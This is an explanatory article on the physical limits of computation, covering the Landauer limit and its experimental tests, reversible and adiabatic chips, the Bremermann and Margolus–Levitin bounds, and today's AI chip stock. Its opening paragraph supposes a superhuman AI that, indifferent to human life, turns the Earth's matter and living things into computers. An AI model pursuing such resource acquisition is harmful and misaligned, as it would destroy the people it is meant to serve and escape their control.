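# The physical limits of computation and the Earth as raw material for computers

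## What does it mean for matter to compute?

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics place on any machine that processes information. They limit how many steps per second a machine can perform with a given amount of energy and how much information a piece of matter can hold. They also set the minimum amount of heat released when information is erased. Some of the groundwork dates from the 1950s and 1960s.

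People have since used these limits in arguments about artificial intelligence. If a machine far more capable than people sought more computing power and was indifferent to human life, it might use the ground, the oceans and the living things there as building material or fuel. How seriously to take this possibility depends partly on how much computation a planet could yield and what would first stop the growth in computing power. The answers depend on what counts as computation, which is less obvious than it may seem.

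### The units

| Term | Meaning | An everyday number |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | The answer to one yes-or-no question, written 0 or 1 | A letter of English text in a computer file takes 8 bits |
| Operation | One elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit | Adding two 64-bit numbers takes roughly 300 operations |
| Instruction | One command to a processor, such as "add these two numbers" | A phone's processor carries out billions per second |
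| FLOP | A floating-point operation: one sum or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part | Working out a 15% tip takes one |
| Energy | The capacity to do work, in joules | Lifting an apple by a metre takes about 1 joule |
| Power | Energy per second, in watts | A microwave oven draws about 1,000 watts |
| Temperature | How vigorously particles jostle, in kelvins above absolute zero | A very warm room is at 300 kelvins (27 °C) |
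| Entropy | How much remains unknown about the exact arrangement of a thing's particles, in joules per kelvin or in bits | A glass of water has about 1,000 joules per kelvin, or 10^26 bits |

Writers often confuse operations, instructions and FLOPs, which can make a comparison wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. A single FLOP, such as multiplying two fractional numbers, takes hundreds or thousands of operations, depending on how many digits the machine keeps.

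The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes entropy as roughly an observer's uncertainty about a system's microscopic state after accounting for its visible properties. Entropy matters for computing because a thing could in principle store as many different messages as it has possible arrangements. The water in the glass has 10^26 bits' worth of possible arrangements, but nobody can use them to store even a short list.

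### From voltages to sums

Numbers are abstract, while a computer is made of silicon and metal with voltages in it. Engineers link the two by agreeing that a high voltage on a certain wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) bases its definition of computing on this link, and a related later paper, *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015), illustrates it with the binary sum 01 + 10, which is 1 + 2 in decimal.

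To add 1 and 2 with an electronic circuit, the user sets some wires to the voltages that stand for 01 and 10. The voltages in the circuit then change according to the laws of physics, and the user reads the result as 11, which is binary for 3. Working out the sum on paper gives the same answer. Once the two methods have agreed often enough, and people have a good theory of how the circuit behaves, they stop checking on paper. In this account, computing means using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation.

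Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, defends a "mechanistic" account, in which a thing can compute even if its states don't stand for anything. It does need parts whose job is to transform one pattern of states into another, by a rule that would work equally well in silicon, brass or water pipes. One advantage of this account is that if a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, Piccinini can call that a mistake, whereas someone who looks only at causes and effects has to say that the calculator correctly computed some other function.

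### Does a rock compute?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil asked how smart a rock is. The blog post *Kurzweil and big numbers* (2005) gives his result, which is that a one-kilogram rock holds at least 10^27 bits and goes through at least 10^42 changes of state per second. A kilogram of matter has around 10^25 atoms, so each atom would hold about a hundred bits, each changing about 10^15 times a second. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab objects that storing even one bit reliably in an atom is hard to imagine. That is a fair complaint, but one bit per atom would still give 10^40 changes a second, and the rock would still not be computing anything useful to anyone.

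We can still interpret the rock as a computer. As it warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises one degree at a time. If we label the successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock behaves exactly like a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) with its output wired back to its input.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this sort of trick into a proof in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) explains it using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07, with the time divided into seven one-minute stretches. Radiation and gravity from outside keep disturbing the rock, so it is never in precisely the same total state twice, and each stretch has its own set of physical states. To match an abstract machine that alternates between states A and B, we can label the rock's states in the odd-numbered stretches A and those in the even-numbered stretches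 B. The rock has then run through ABABABA, as the machine should. The same relabelling works for any machine that takes no input. John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a looser argument, and suggested that under the right interpretation the wall of a room is running WordStar, an early word processor.

If Putnam and Searle are right, everything runs every program, so calling something a computer tells us nothing about it. The obvious weakness, which the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out in 1996, is that the states are labelled afterwards. To find the reading under which the wall runs WordStar, someone has to work out what WordStar would do and then match the wall's states to it, so using the wall saves no work. For practical purposes, this objection may be enough.

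Chalmers wanted a test that does not depend on anybody's purposes, so he asked what would have happened in other circumstances. If the warm rock were returned to its starting temperature in the evening, it would cool. If conditions around Putnam's rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it would have entered a state that the scheme does not label. A real implementation has to make the right transition from a given state however it reached that state, and it also has to get right the transitions that do not occur on a particular run.

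Chalmers shows in the same paper that these demands are weaker than they seem. A rock containing a reliable clock and a "dial" that stays wherever someone sets it would meet both of them for every machine without inputs. Chalmers therefore also requires the machine's state to consist of separate parts, in separate places, each of which changes in a way that depends on the others. Relabelling can fake this structure only if every part keeps a record of all the parts at every step. A fake with three parts triples in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size, so a physical object is unlikely to meet the requirement by accident.

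Chalmers grants that a rock computes something, if only the trivial program with a single state. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's 2002 rejoinder, continued the argument. The dispute is heated mainly because of a worry in the philosophy of mind that a rock running the right program would have thoughts. Either outcome is acceptable to someone who only wants to get answers out of matter, because they need changes they can control and repeat and a final state they can read, and a rock offers none of these.

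### Counting state changes

Some of the largest figures in the literature are counts of changes of state, whether or not those changes are useful. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. He counts one or more bits for every particle and one or more operations for every interaction between particles. For comparison, he estimates, erring on the high side, that all human-built computers had performed about 10^31 operations up to about 2001.

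Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, interprets 10^120 as the maximum number of operations that a computer built from all the matter in the universe could have performed by now. It is also the minimum number of steps that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. It counts the operations the universe itself has performed only "if one chooses to regard the universe as performing a computation." Nearly all of that computation would consist of particles moving and colliding, so the universe would mostly be computing what it will do next. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) rejects the equivalent claim about a thrown rock, which follows its path whether or not anyone has a model of it.

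In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd gives two physical reasons why an ordinary laptop falls short of the limits. Almost all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, where it performs no logic. The laptop also uses billions of electrons to register each bit, when in principle one particle would do. This redundancy keeps the bit stable, so a small disturbance from the surroundings does not flip it. The higher limits assume complete control over the exact state of the matter, which Lloyd says will be difficult to attain.

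Reading the answer is also a problem. Reading 10^23 bits of memory one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

A figure like 10^42 for a one-kilogram rock is best taken as an upper bound. If the physics behind it is right, no arrangement of that kilogram can do better by the same means. How close a real machine could come is an engineering question. *Computronium* is the name for hypothetical matter that computes as well as its mass allows.

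### What exists today

The usual yardstick for AI hardware is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer chips exist, but analysts still measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* uses the 16-bit rate. The chip draws 700 watts, a little less than a microwave oven.

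The research group Epoch AI tracks how many such chips the world has. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the total at around 20 million in May. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch's July count covered some 60 large data centres with the capacity of 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power. That would make the world total about 44 million. The July count includes sites still under construction, which probably explains part of the jump.

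At 10^15 FLOPs per second per chip, the range is 2 to 4 × 10^22 FLOPs per second. This figure will soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If one FLOP takes roughly a thousand operations, all the AI chips in the world together perform a few times 10^25 operations per second. By Kurzweil's count, a single rock performs more than 10^16 times as many.

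### What more computing would need

Building far beyond today's stock of chips would take energy and matter. The chips that Epoch counted in January need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The matter would go into the chips and the power stations and cooling equipment around them.

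Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a chip leaves as heat, and a chip that cannot shed heat as fast as it draws power soon fails. Better designs can reduce the heat per step, but a machine that erases information must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, called the Landauer limit.

The last constraint is the time signals take to travel. Light covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, during which a 2-gigahertz processor completes two cycles. Communication already affects how people rate hardware. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOPs per second. Spreading a machine out gives it more surface to lose heat from, but messages between its parts then have to travel farther.

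## How much heat must a computation give off?

Most of the heat a chip gives off results from its design. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum heat that any machine must release when it erases a bit. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). The limit is tiny, and a machine that erased nothing could in principle get below it.

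### Why erasing a bit produces heat

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs might have been 00, 01 or 10, and nobody can tell which from the output. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, call a step like this logically irreversible. The simplest example is resetting a bit to 0 whatever its previous value.

The bit can be modeled as a ball in one of two dips with a hump between them, where the left dip stands for 0 and the right dip for 1. The limit follows from this model in four steps.

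1. Before the reset, the ball is equally likely to be in either dip. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit of entropy, which is k ln 2 in joules per kelvin (ln 2 is about 0.69).
2. After the reset, the ball is certainly in the left dip, so the memory has lost that entropy.
3. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must have gained at least k ln 2.
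4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by taking in heat, and a gain of k ln 2 takes kT ln 2 of it.

Lyke, Mee and colleagues give a more basic reason in *On the energy consequences of information for spacecraft systems*. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics never turn two different exact arrangements of particles into the same one. Suppose the surroundings could be in any of N arrangements before the reset. The ball could be in either dip, so the ball and surroundings together had 2N possible arrangements, which the reset must turn into 2N different ones. Since the ball now always sits on the left, the surroundings must have 2N possible arrangements instead of N. The record of where the ball was is now in the motion of their molecules, where nobody can read it.

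At 300 K the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, so one joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, the limit is a hundred times lower, at 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. Refrigerating a computer in a warm room doesn't lower the minimum heat released into the room. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to pump one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, so 100 joules end up in the room. A lower temperature helps only if the computer can release its heat directly into cold surroundings.

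A bit with a predictable value can be erased with less heat, because it holds less entropy. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that a machine could in theory erase information by drawing on another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead of energy.

### Measuring the limit

Nobody could test the principle for about fifty years, because no thermometer can detect 10^-21 joules. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and the 2015 paper describes it in detail. They suspended a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water and trapped it with a laser. The beam switched between two spots 10,000 times a second, too fast for the bead to follow, so the bead behaved as if it had two dips to rest in.

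At first the barrier between the dips was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop over it by chance. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser until the barrier was only 2.2 kT high. They then moved the container, so that the flow of water pushed the bead towards the dip for 0, and turned the laser back up. They recorded the bead's path with a camera and used it to calculate the heat. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as they pushed more slowly, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT.

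The erasure put the bead in the correct dip at most about 95% of the time, because the bead could hop back while the barrier was rising. The figure of 0.72 kT comes only from runs in which the erasure succeeded. Some runs gave off less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat. This does not violate the limit, which applies to the average over many runs.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) fixed the problem of incomplete erasure. A camera located a particle 200 nanometres wide every hundredth of a second, and a computer set voltages that pushed it as two real dips would have. This let them use a barrier of 13 kT, which the particle almost never crossed by chance. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of energy. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the particle towards either side, so it ended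 up in a random dip and no information was lost. The control took 0.05 kT. I find it hard to explain that difference except by the merging of two states into one.

Real memories use solid parts. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues measured the heat from flipping a nanomagnet, a magnetic dot small enough to serve as a memory bit. They found 4.2 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, 44% above the Landauer limit. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) got close to the limit with a tiny mechanical device and related the heat to how often the bit failed to reset.

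Other groups have tested the principle in quantum systems. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) used one trapped ion. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, used thousands of rubidium atoms in two parallel clouds, close enough for atoms to tunnel between them. They cut the link in about two milliseconds and followed the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds more. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, and tracked entropy, energy and shared information. The results matched a generalised form of Landauer's principle. The experiment supports the wider theory, but it did not involve erasing a bit, so it gives no new figure for the heat released by a reset.

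The newest candidate for a low-energy memory is a vortex, a whirlpool of current in a superconductor. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) switched one between two positions. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the energy used at about five times the limit, at −269 °C. Moving that heat into a warm room would multiply the energy needed by about 70, even with a perfect refrigerator.

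### Is the proof circular?

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued, at first with John Earman, that the usual proofs of Landauer's principle are circular. The dispute goes back to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules in a box of gas and opens a door to let the fast ones through one way and the slow ones the other. One side heats up and the other cools, apparently with no work done, which would break the second law. The standard answer, which Charles Bennett of IBM and Oliver Penrose reached independently, is that the demon must eventually erase its notes on the molecules, and the heat this gives off cancels the gain.

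But step 3 of the derivation above assumed the second law. Norton argues that if the law applies to the demon, the law alone means the demon must fail, and appealing to information adds nothing. If the law might not apply, the derivation no longer proves Landauer's principle. Norton also objects to step 1, which gives a bit of unknown value the same entropy as a ball that wanders between both dips. He argues that a stored bit stays on one side, and our ignorance of which side is not a physical property of the memory.

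Bennett replied in 2003 that the principle is, in a sense, a restatement of the second law, but that it still helps to explain where the demon goes wrong. The counting argument in Lyke and colleagues' paper better answers the objection about ignorance. A reset mechanism has to work on both a 0 and a 1 without anyone adjusting it, and the two cases have to end in different overall arrangements whether or not anybody knows the starting value. Deriving a definite amount of heat from this still requires assuming that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium.

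Anyone who accepts the second law can use the limit, so the circularity hardly matters to an engineer. Norton later argued that at the scale of molecules, every step needs a hard enough push to overcome random jostling, and that this push creates more entropy than Landauer's minimum. If he is right, this matters more, because real machines face a higher minimum, even if they erase nothing. The experiments cannot settle the question because they count only the work done on the particle and leave out the laser, camera and computer.

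### Why speed and reliability cost extra

Pushing a bead through water twice as fast takes twice the force over the same distance, so it produces twice the heat from drag. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the average heat was about 0.69 kT plus 8.15 kT divided by the duration of the push in seconds. A ten-second erasure gave off about 1.5 kT. If the formula still held at one second, the erasure would give off nearly 9 kT.

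Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed in 2020 that the extra heat from erasing a bit in a finite time is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so it reaches zero only for an infinitely slow erasure. The time needed to get close to the minimum depends on the hardware. A bead in water is large and sluggish, but in 2018 Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues reported erasing bits in molecular magnets at 1 K quickly and with close to the minimum heat.

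Reliability also takes energy. The chance that random thermal motion flips a signal of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). A chip with 10^11 transistors, each switching up to 10^9 times a second, makes up to 10^20 switches a second. Limiting errors to one a second requires signals of about 46 kT, and limiting them to one a year requires about 63 kT. Lyke and colleagues quote a more realistic engineering limit of 80 to 100 kT from the physicist Richard Feynman. Ordinary chips turn this energy into heat, though a machine does not have to.

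### How far today's chips are from the limit

In an ordinary chip, a 1 is a small electric charge on a wire. To write the 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply, and half the energy drawn turns to heat on the way. To write a 0, another transistor connects the wire to ground, and the other half turns to heat. Standard CMOS, the usual technology for making chips, discards all the signal energy in every switching cycle (Hänninen, Snider and Lent, *Adiabatic CMOS*, 2014). Lyke and colleagues put the practical minimum for this kind of switching at 1,000 to 10,000 kT.

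Whole chips are further from the Landauer limit. An H100 draws 700 watts for 10^15 FLOPs per second, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. If each FLOP takes a thousand operations, each operation uses about 240,000 times the limit. One logical step can involve several transistors, and the chip also uses energy to move data along wires and fetch it from memory. All the AI chips in the world need more than 10 gigawatts, but could run on around 100 kilowatts if every operation erased one bit at exactly the limit.

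Chips designed for a single job come closer to the limit. Lyke and colleagues estimated the minimum energy for SHA-256, the scrambling function that Bitcoin's computers run repeatedly, by counting the bit erasures in its steps and multiplying by the minimum energy per erasure. Each run takes about 440,000 erasures, or 1.45 × 10^-15 joules. The best Bitcoin machines now use around 10^-11 joules per run, about 7,000 times as much. Lyke and colleagues found that moving from general-purpose processors to custom chips had improved efficiency ten-million-fold in less than a decade.

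The blog post *Bit operations*, written around the time of GPT-4, found that supercomputers had become about 1,000 times more efficient in twenty years. At that rate, they would reach the Landauer limit in about fifty more years. Lyke and colleagues' practical minimum makes it unlikely that the trend will last that long with ordinary switching. To go much further, engineers would have to recover the signal energy instead of discarding it.

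### Running a computation backwards

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, so a computer could avoid it by using only steps it can undo. One such step is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it erases no information. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged.

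The trouble is that every step leaves bits behind. The memory fills with working notes, and wiping them would release the heat that the machine had saved. Landauer thought that keeping the notes would only postpone the erasure. In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing anything, which Works in Progress compares to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every trace of the walk. Multiplying 12 by 13 shows how it works:

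| Stage | Input | Working notes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 13 | blank | blank |
| Run forward | 12, 13 | 36, 120, 156 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 12, 13 | 36, 120, 156 | 156 |
| Run backward | 12, 13 | blank | 156 |

Copying the answer into blank memory is reversible, because different answers leave different copies. Running the computation backward then undoes each step and returns the notes to blank. Erasing the answer later to reuse its space gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, however many steps the computation took.

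The scheme roughly doubles the running time, and the notes grow with every step, so a long computation would need an enormous memory. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, by Grochow and Wolpert, lists many papers on trading time against memory. Bennett's 1989 method saves the machine's state only at checkpoints, and goes back to clear early checkpoints once later ones exist. Suppose we split a computation into 1,000 equal stretches. With groups of ten, the method needs at most 28 saved states at once and takes about seven times as long as a single forward run. With pairs (and 1,024 stretches), it needs only 11 saved states but takes 58 times as long as a forward run. Klaus-Jörn Lange and colleagues showed in 2000 that a reversible machine can run with essentially no extra memory, but the time may then grow exponentially.

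Laboratory measurements support the basic idea. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a reversible operation on a bit with a signal energy of 30 kT that gave off only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit.

### Errors still produce heat

A reversible computer can undo only the steps it took, so if noise flips a bit halfway through, running backward no longer leaves its notes blank. The machine has to find and correct errors as it goes. If one bit in a million has flipped, recording which one takes about 20 bits, and the machine has to erase that record after making the correction. Each error therefore adds at least about 20 kT ln 2 of heat, and a reversible machine's minimum heat depends on how often errors occur. Quantum computers also give off heat when they correct errors, and *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*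 predicts that quantum error correction will give off more heat than classical error correction.

### Slower steps, less heat

Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still switches its wires abruptly between high and low voltage. Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually. Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V over a time t takes a current of CV/t. If t is much longer than RC, the natural charging time of a wire with resistance R, this current produces C²V²R/t of heat in total, so doubling t halves the heat per step.

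The two techniques depend on each other. To drain a wire gently, the power supply has to start at the wire's existing voltage, so the circuit must still hold some record of whether the wire is at 1 or 0. Without that record, the circuit can only connect the wire to a fixed voltage and let the charge rush out.

Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed of a reversible chip cuts its energy use to a quarter. That is energy per second, since the chip takes half as many steps and each gives off half as much heat. Two such chips together match the speed of the original for half the power, provided the job can be split between them. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed would together need a tenth of the power. Reversible computing uses more matter to save energy, which suits a machine that is short of power or cooling but has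 plenty of material.

Slowing a computation down reduces the heat per step only up to a point. Transistors leak a little current even when idle, so more charge leaks during a slower step, and eventually this extra leakage produces more heat than slowing down saves.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the best-known attempt at reversible computing in ordinary silicon. Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations predicted an energy saving of 50%. Most of the engineering effort had gone into the resonator, which moves energy back and forth between the power supply and the logic. The logic was simple, consisting of adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a line).

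In an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with this kind of on-chip power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If these factors are the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29%, which fits the Science News figure, and the capacitors saved 44%.

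Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic circuits are slow and adding chips to compensate costs money. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years, but its website, with news up to September 2026, lists no product. A 30% saving would bring the H100 from 240,000 times the Landauer limit to about 170,000 times.

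## How fast can a given amount of energy compute?

A reversible computer can avoid most of the heat of computing, but its working parts still need energy. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change, though that energy does not have to be used up. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, pointed out that the uncertainty principle does not require a fast switch to turn any energy into heat. They left open whether a logic step needs a minimum amount of time.

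### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and "processing" a bit means sending it from one part of the computer to another, such as from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

Bremermann supposed that a computer represents information by amounts of energy, and that it can tell two amounts apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. With seven units of ΔE available, a single component could be at any of eight levels, from 0 to 7, and so represent three bits. Seven components that each hold either nothing or one unit could represent seven bits with the same energy. A total energy E can therefore represent at most E/ΔE bits.

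Bremermann took the uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy for a time Δt leaves an uncertainty of at least h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). If so, a computer with available energy E can read at most E/h bits per second. A mass m has at most mc² of energy available, so the limit per unit mass is c²/h, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, which Bremermann rounded up.

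On these figures, a computer as heavy as the Earth could process at most about 10^93 bits in the age of the Earth, which Bremermann put at up to 10 billion years. With the modern age of 4.5 billion years and no rounding, the total is about 10^92. That is too few for many searches. Chess, for example, has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, so at one bit per sequence the computer could process only one in 10^28 of them. Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not solve the problems of pattern recognition and theorem proving.

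### A wrong argument with a nearly right answer

Bremermann called the limit a conjecture, and its weak step concerns measurement. Lloyd writes that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that a precise measurement of energy need not take a long time. The time-energy uncertainty relation limits how fast the system itself changes. A system with a spread of possible energies ΔE needs a time of at least πħ/2ΔE (where ħ is h/2π) to reach a state that can be reliably distinguished from its earlier one.

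In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bekenstein and Schiffer also call the measurement version "not a theorem", though they sometimes use it as a rough guide. They object that Bremermann's later papers put quantum noise into a formula that Claude Shannon derived for classical signals.

Even so, Bekenstein and Schiffer arrived at the same number with a different argument. A signal that lasts a time τ is made of quanta whose energies are roughly whole multiples of h/τ. There are at most 2^(Eτ/h) ways to combine such quanta without exceeding a total energy E, so the signal can carry at most Eτ/h bits, or E/h bits per second. The proof covers a single communication channel, and they deliberately left computation out of their review. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) derives similar limits from two standard results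 of quantum theory, without Bremermann's plausibility arguments.

### Flipping one bit

The stronger result for computers is the Margolus–Levitin bound, which Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published in 1998. It limits how quickly a quantum system can move to a state orthogonal to its current one. Two states are orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart. For example, a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, might be an atomic nucleus whose spin points up for 0 and down for 1. Those two states are orthogonal, but up and slightly tilted are not, because a measurement would usually give the same result for both.

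A quantum system can have several possible energies at once, each with its own probability. We can picture each energy ε as a clock hand that starts at 12 o'clock and makes ε/h turns per second. The hand's length is the probability of that energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the hands, added together as arrows, cancel out.

In the fastest possible flip, the qubit has an even chance of energy 0 or 2E, so its average energy is E. The hand for energy 0 stays at 12 o'clock, and the hand for energy 2E makes 2E/h turns per second. The two hands cancel when the moving one reaches 6 o'clock. That half-turn takes h/4E, or πħ/2E. Another half-turn returns the qubit to its starting state.

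A small chance of a huge energy might seem to allow a faster flip at the same average. Its hand would spin very quickly, but it would be too short to cancel the others. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that no mixture of energies does better, using the inequality

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), for x ≥ 0.

They set x = εt/ħ for each possible energy and took the average, weighted by probability. The average cosine is then the vertical part of the combined arrow, and the average sine is its horizontal part. Both are zero when the hands cancel, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t must be at least πħ/2E. Earlier proofs had used only the spread of energies. That spread can be arbitrarily large for a given average, so those proofs set no limit on a system when only its average energy was known.

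A system that passes through a long sequence of states, all different, can change state only half as fast as a qubit flipping back and forth between two.

| Limit | Rate | With one joule |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann: bits sent | E/h | 1.5 × 10^33 per second |
| Margolus–Levitin: a long run of different states | 2E/h | 3.0 × 10^33 per second |
| Margolus–Levitin: flipping between two states | 4E/h, or 2E/πħ | 6.0 × 10^33 per second |

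Lloyd uses the highest rate for simple operations such as NOT and the Toffoli gate, and half that rate for operations that go through more states. Small quantum computers already work at this limit, if E means the energy of the interaction that flips the qubit. Ordinary chips run far below it. The energy an H100 uses for one FLOP, 7 × 10^-13 joules, could in principle flip a bit in 2 × 10^-22 seconds, about two trillion times shorter than one tick of its clock.

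### Sharing the energy among many gates

If one gate gets all the energy E, it can flip 2E/πħ times a second. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each can flip only a thousandth as often, so the total is unchanged. Lloyd concludes that the limit on total operations per second does not depend on the computer's design. Spreading the energy over many gates suits jobs that split into many parts, but a job whose steps must follow one another runs faster with the energy concentrated in a few gates.

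The limits for the parts of a machine can be added up because average energies add. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (Cao, Chen and Li, 2008) notes that energy spreads generally do not add, so limits based on spread could not be added up across the parts.

### Which energy counts

The E in the bound is the system's average energy above its ground state, the state with the lowest possible energy. Margolus and Levitin add in a footnote that if something rules out all energies below a certain level, we should measure from that level instead.

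A kilogram of matter has a rest energy (mc²) of 9 × 10^16 joules, and both Bremermann's figure and Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer include all of it. But nearly all the mass is in protons and neutrons, which do not turn into light or heat under ordinary conditions. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about one two-billionth of its rest energy, and splitting a kilogram of uranium releases a little under a thousandth. If the protons and neutrons have to survive, their rest energy is below the starting level, according to the footnote, and adds nothing to the computer's speed. Releasing all the rest energy would take something like annihilation with antimatter.

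Energy above the ground state doesn't guarantee any change either. An isolated atom with an exactly definite energy never reaches an orthogonal state, because its state has only one rotating phase and no others to cancel it. To someone passing in a train, the same atom moves through a series of distinct positions. Margolus and Levitin exclude such changes by counting only the states a system passes through in its own rest frame.

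### A computer that hardly changes state

The theorem sets a speed limit on computing only if each operation brings the computer to a new orthogonal state. Operations in today's chips do this, since a wire at 1 is easy to tell from a wire at 0. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Stephen Jordan, 2017) showed that a quantum computer could compute without reaching a new orthogonal state at every operation.

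The clock in Jordan's design is a row of qubits containing a single 1. When the 1 moves one place to the right, the machine applies the next gate of the program. Jordan spreads the 1, in a quantum superposition, over a stretch of the row about as long as the program. Moving it one place then barely changes the overall state, much as a kilometre-long train that moves a metre still covers nearly the same track. If the 1 always had a definite position, each move would produce an orthogonal state and the usual limit would apply.

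A clock spread out like this would normally mix finished and unfinished versions of the computation. To prevent that, Jordan adds idle gates, which do nothing, before and after the program. The 1 starts among the first idle gates, before any real gate has acted, and ends among the last ones, after all the real gates have acted. On the way, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many gates the program has. It is very uncertain when each gate acts, but the gates still act in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, each set of idle gates is twice as long as the program, and a measurement at the end finds the completed answer at least 88% of the time.

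With interactions of fixed strength, making a program a thousand times longer cuts the gate rate by a factor of a thousand and the energy by a factor of a million. The number of gates per second per joule therefore rises by a factor of a thousand, and it has no upper limit as programs get longer. A second version of the design keeps the gate rate constant while the energy spread shrinks. This version avoids the limits based on energy spread but not the one based on average energy, because its average energy stays well above the ground state.

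Jordan's method has several costs:

- The clock needs at least one extra qubit for each gate in the program. Jordan can cut this to roughly the square root of the number of gates, but six qubits then have to interact at once instead of four.
- The design saves energy without making the computer faster. To raise the gate rate at constant energy, the interactions between qubits would have to grow stronger as the program grew longer. Jordan leaves open whether any design can avoid this.
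- Nobody knew whether such a machine could correct its errors while running on so little energy.

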